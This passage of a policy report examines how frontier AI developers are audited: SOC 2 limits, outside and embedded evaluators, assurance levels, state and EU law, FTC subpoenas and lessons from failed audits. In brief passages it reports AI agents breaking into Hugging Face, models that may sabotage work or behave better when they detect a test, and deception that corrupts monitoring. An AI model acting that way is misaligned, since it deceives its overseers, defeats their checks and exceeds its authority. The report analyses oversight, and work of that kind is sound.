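| ISO 42001 certificate | The company has a similar system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities and impact assessments | Whether a particular model is safe, or whether the company kept the promises in its safety framework |

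A SOC 2 Type 2 report comes closest to testing whether controls work in practice. One SOC 2 criterion requires a company to register and authorise new users before issuing them credentials. But a company could meet this access rule even if customers gave false names, as long as it had authorised each account.

Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers extends beyond such technical subjects to governance or compliance with safety frameworks. A developer could extend it to customer vetting fairly cheaply. Accounting firms can add criteria to a SOC 2 audit, so Anthropic or OpenAI could ask its existing auditor, which would already know the company's systems, to sample approval files for the most powerful models.

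### Outside evaluators

A few specialist organisations test AI models for dangerous abilities. METR studies how well models can act on their own, and Apollo Research focuses on whether they deceive people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that most of this work was limited at the start of 2026. Evaluators could usually only send the model requests, as customers do, and had a few days to a few weeks to test it before its release. Some developers replaced the model during the test or set such low usage limits that the evaluators could hardly work.

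METR went further when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. It examined Anthropic's method, test results, safeguards and information about how people used the models. In another case, METR read a safety document without redactions and could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. This is useful even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong, because readers can't judge what a company has left out.

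In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing finished models was no longer enough. It pointed out that such tests could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the risk depends partly on procedures, such as whether the company monitors every copy of the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain work from such a rule, but its argument about timing is sound.

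Anthropic pledged to accept evaluators on these terms, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants in a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise.

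The terms differ between evaluators. The table compares those described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* with the older arrangements.

| Review | Access | Independence | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 or ISO audit | Records and staff within a scope the company sets | The company chooses and pays the auditor, who must follow professional standards | The certificate; customers usually get a full SOC 2 report only if they agree to keep it confidential |
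| Typical test before release | Requests to the model, for days or weeks | The evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model | Whatever a confidential contract allows |
| METR's review for Anthropic | Anthropic's method, test results, safeguards and deployment information | Anthropic invited METR and did not have to | METR's assessment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people inside the company for four months, with access limited to the agreed subject | OpenAI's terms cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of the work |
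| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks, to review OpenAI's alignment tests | The same terms | Its own conclusions, for OpenAI and the public |

Apollo's right to describe the limits of its review may prove the most useful term in the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to show it certain records, Apollo can say so, and readers will know that a clean result does not cover those records.

Assessors' findings can still come out late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers give companies time for the same good reason, that describing an unrepaired flaw is dangerous, but they normally set a deadline. Without one, a company could delay an embarrassing report for as long as the repair took.

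The waiting periods matter because the field is small. Mikita Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge that few people have, but they also mean that evaluators may be judging former colleagues or future employers.

Apollo and Transluce will both study how OpenAI's models behave, so neither will learn much about its customers. Brundage and colleagues noted that evaluators rarely test controls across a whole service, for example by checking whether the company would notice someone dividing a harmful task among several accounts. A fair test of customer vetting also needs an applicant who gets no special treatment, so an evaluator working inside the company is poorly placed to run one. OpenAI knows who Apollo's staff are and treats them specially. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for researchers who break a company's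 terms of service in good faith.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI's main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

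| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Full safety documents, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud |
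| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including decisions as the company makes them | Elaborate deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus checks of the hardware and surprise inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. It counts METR's review for Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. In January it forecast that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of 2026, and that the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

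A check of customer vetting needs at least AAL-2, because auditors at lower levels don't compare written policy with what staff did. In the paper's example, an auditor at this level concludes that the company followed its approval procedure for one release. For customer vetting, an auditor could similarly conclude that two people had approved each of 59 randomly chosen high-risk accounts.

The largest developers can afford these checks. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Skilled people are harder to find. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on this kind of safety assessment, many of them for governments. Several of its authors work for METR and Apollo, which could get more business if companies adopted the proposal, so the paper's estimates of demand warrant some caution.

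### What the law requires

California and New York require large developers to write and publish their safety policies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the two laws. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers its law. The European code of practice is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. "Not examined" marks points this comparison doesn't cover.

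| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Companies began signing in 2025 |
| Who is covered | Developers of the largest models; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers | Companies that sign and whose models pose "systemic risk"; Meta has not signed |
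| What they must write down | A public safety framework, and a report on each new model | A public safety framework | Similar to California | A safety framework, and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office |
| Who audits | Nobody has to; developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators | Nobody has to | An independent auditor, every year | Independent evaluators test models, if the company can find qualified ones |
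| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Not examined | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Not examined | None under the code; under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

The European fine could matter to a company of Anthropic's size, because three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. A single state fine of $1 million would not matter to such a company, although a state could fine it for several violations, and the publicity might do more harm than the fine.

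The code is also the only one of the four that comes close to requiring internal audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risks adequately. The company can give this job to its own auditors or to outsiders.

None of the four directly requires a developer to establish who its customers are. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so the state can penalise a company that promises in its framework to vet users of a dangerous capability and then doesn't. The European code gives access limited to vetted users as one example of a safeguard, but companies can choose others. Illinois's auditors will presumably also compare a developer's conduct with its framework, in which case they would examine customer vetting only if the framework promised it.

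This gives developers a reason to promise less, and a cautious lawyer might move the vetting procedure out of the framework and into internal policy. Legislators could avoid this by listing the subjects every framework must cover. Customer vetting for restricted models would be an obvious one to include, since Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York laws only partly cover deliberate misuse.

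Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed further weaknesses of those two laws, as well as AVERI's case for auditing whole companies instead of single models. Customer vetting is a good reason to audit whole companies, because an auditor could test a model for a year without learning who had bought access to it.

### The FTC's demands

Unlike any evaluator, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel a company to produce documents and witnesses. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry it had begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic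 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies received demands too. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models.

A subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it will probably compare what the companies told the public with what they did. If a developer said it vetted everyone who used a restricted model, but its records showed otherwise, the FTC might treat the statement as deceptive.

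The FTC has often settled such cases by requiring a company to get an outside assessment every two years for up to 20 years. The value of these orders depends on the quality of the assessments. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012. The accounting firm PwC later told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively between early 2015 and early 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users without their permission.

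### Should evaluators need a licence?

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators would need no licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". If the bill overrode Illinois's law, the only annual audit duty in the table would end before the first audit.

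The objections to licensing evaluators are reasonable. A new agency would need years to write an examination, and by then the tests it required might be obsolete. Few people are qualified, so slow licensing could also leave developers with nobody to hire. But if anyone can call themselves an evaluator, a developer can choose the one who asks the fewest questions, and the public would have trouble telling that evaluator's review from one by METR.

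Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators earn accreditation in particular specialities. A nonprofit with government approval would inspect their work and could withdraw the accreditation. The nonprofit would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Unaccredited researchers could still test models, but developers could not use their work to satisfy a legal duty. This middle option seems better than either full licensing or no licensing.

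### How audits have failed

The case for auditing AI developers rests partly on the success of financial audits, which let people invest in companies without inspecting the books themselves. But financial audits have also failed badly, and several causes of those failures are already present in AI.

Companies choose and pay their own auditors. The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, so objecting to Enron's accounts could have cost Andersen both fees. An AI evaluator that refuses all fees still has a similar problem, because it needs the developer's permission to access the next model.

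An audit's scope being too narrow is harder to notice, because every statement in the report may be true. An auditor might approve the public version of a model while a few partners use a version with weaker safeguards. An auditor checking customer vetting who sampled only Anthropic's direct customers would miss the large share of its business that comes through cloud marketplaces.

Checks can also become routine. Inspectors from the accounting oversight board have repeatedly criticised auditors for completing checklists without thinking about what could be wrong. Checks can weaken, too, when a regulator delegates them to the company it oversees. By the time regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In an internal survey, 39% of the employees who did this work for the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. Two of the aircraft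 crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

Even careful auditors seldom catch deliberate fraud. Brundage compares the risk in AI to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A model may likewise behave better when it detects a test, and a vetting team may work more carefully during an audit.

Changing who pays the auditors could help with the first of these problems. Insurers, regulators or large customers could pay them, or every developer could contribute to a common fund. A levy of 0.01% on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised about $3.3 million, enough for perhaps three audits at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one method, because few have been tested.

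One good test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories received a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the payment rule. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging a safety framework. But checking whether a file contains two approvals is more like measuring smoke, so customer vetting would be a sensible place to try the same arrangement.

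Auditors could also state the assumptions behind each finding and let the finding lapse when one of them changes, such as when the developer adds a reseller or changes its definition of a high-risk account. They could vary the sample each year and include every channel customers use to access a model. Between audits, the body that oversees the auditors could submit test applications without telling the vetting team when to expect them.
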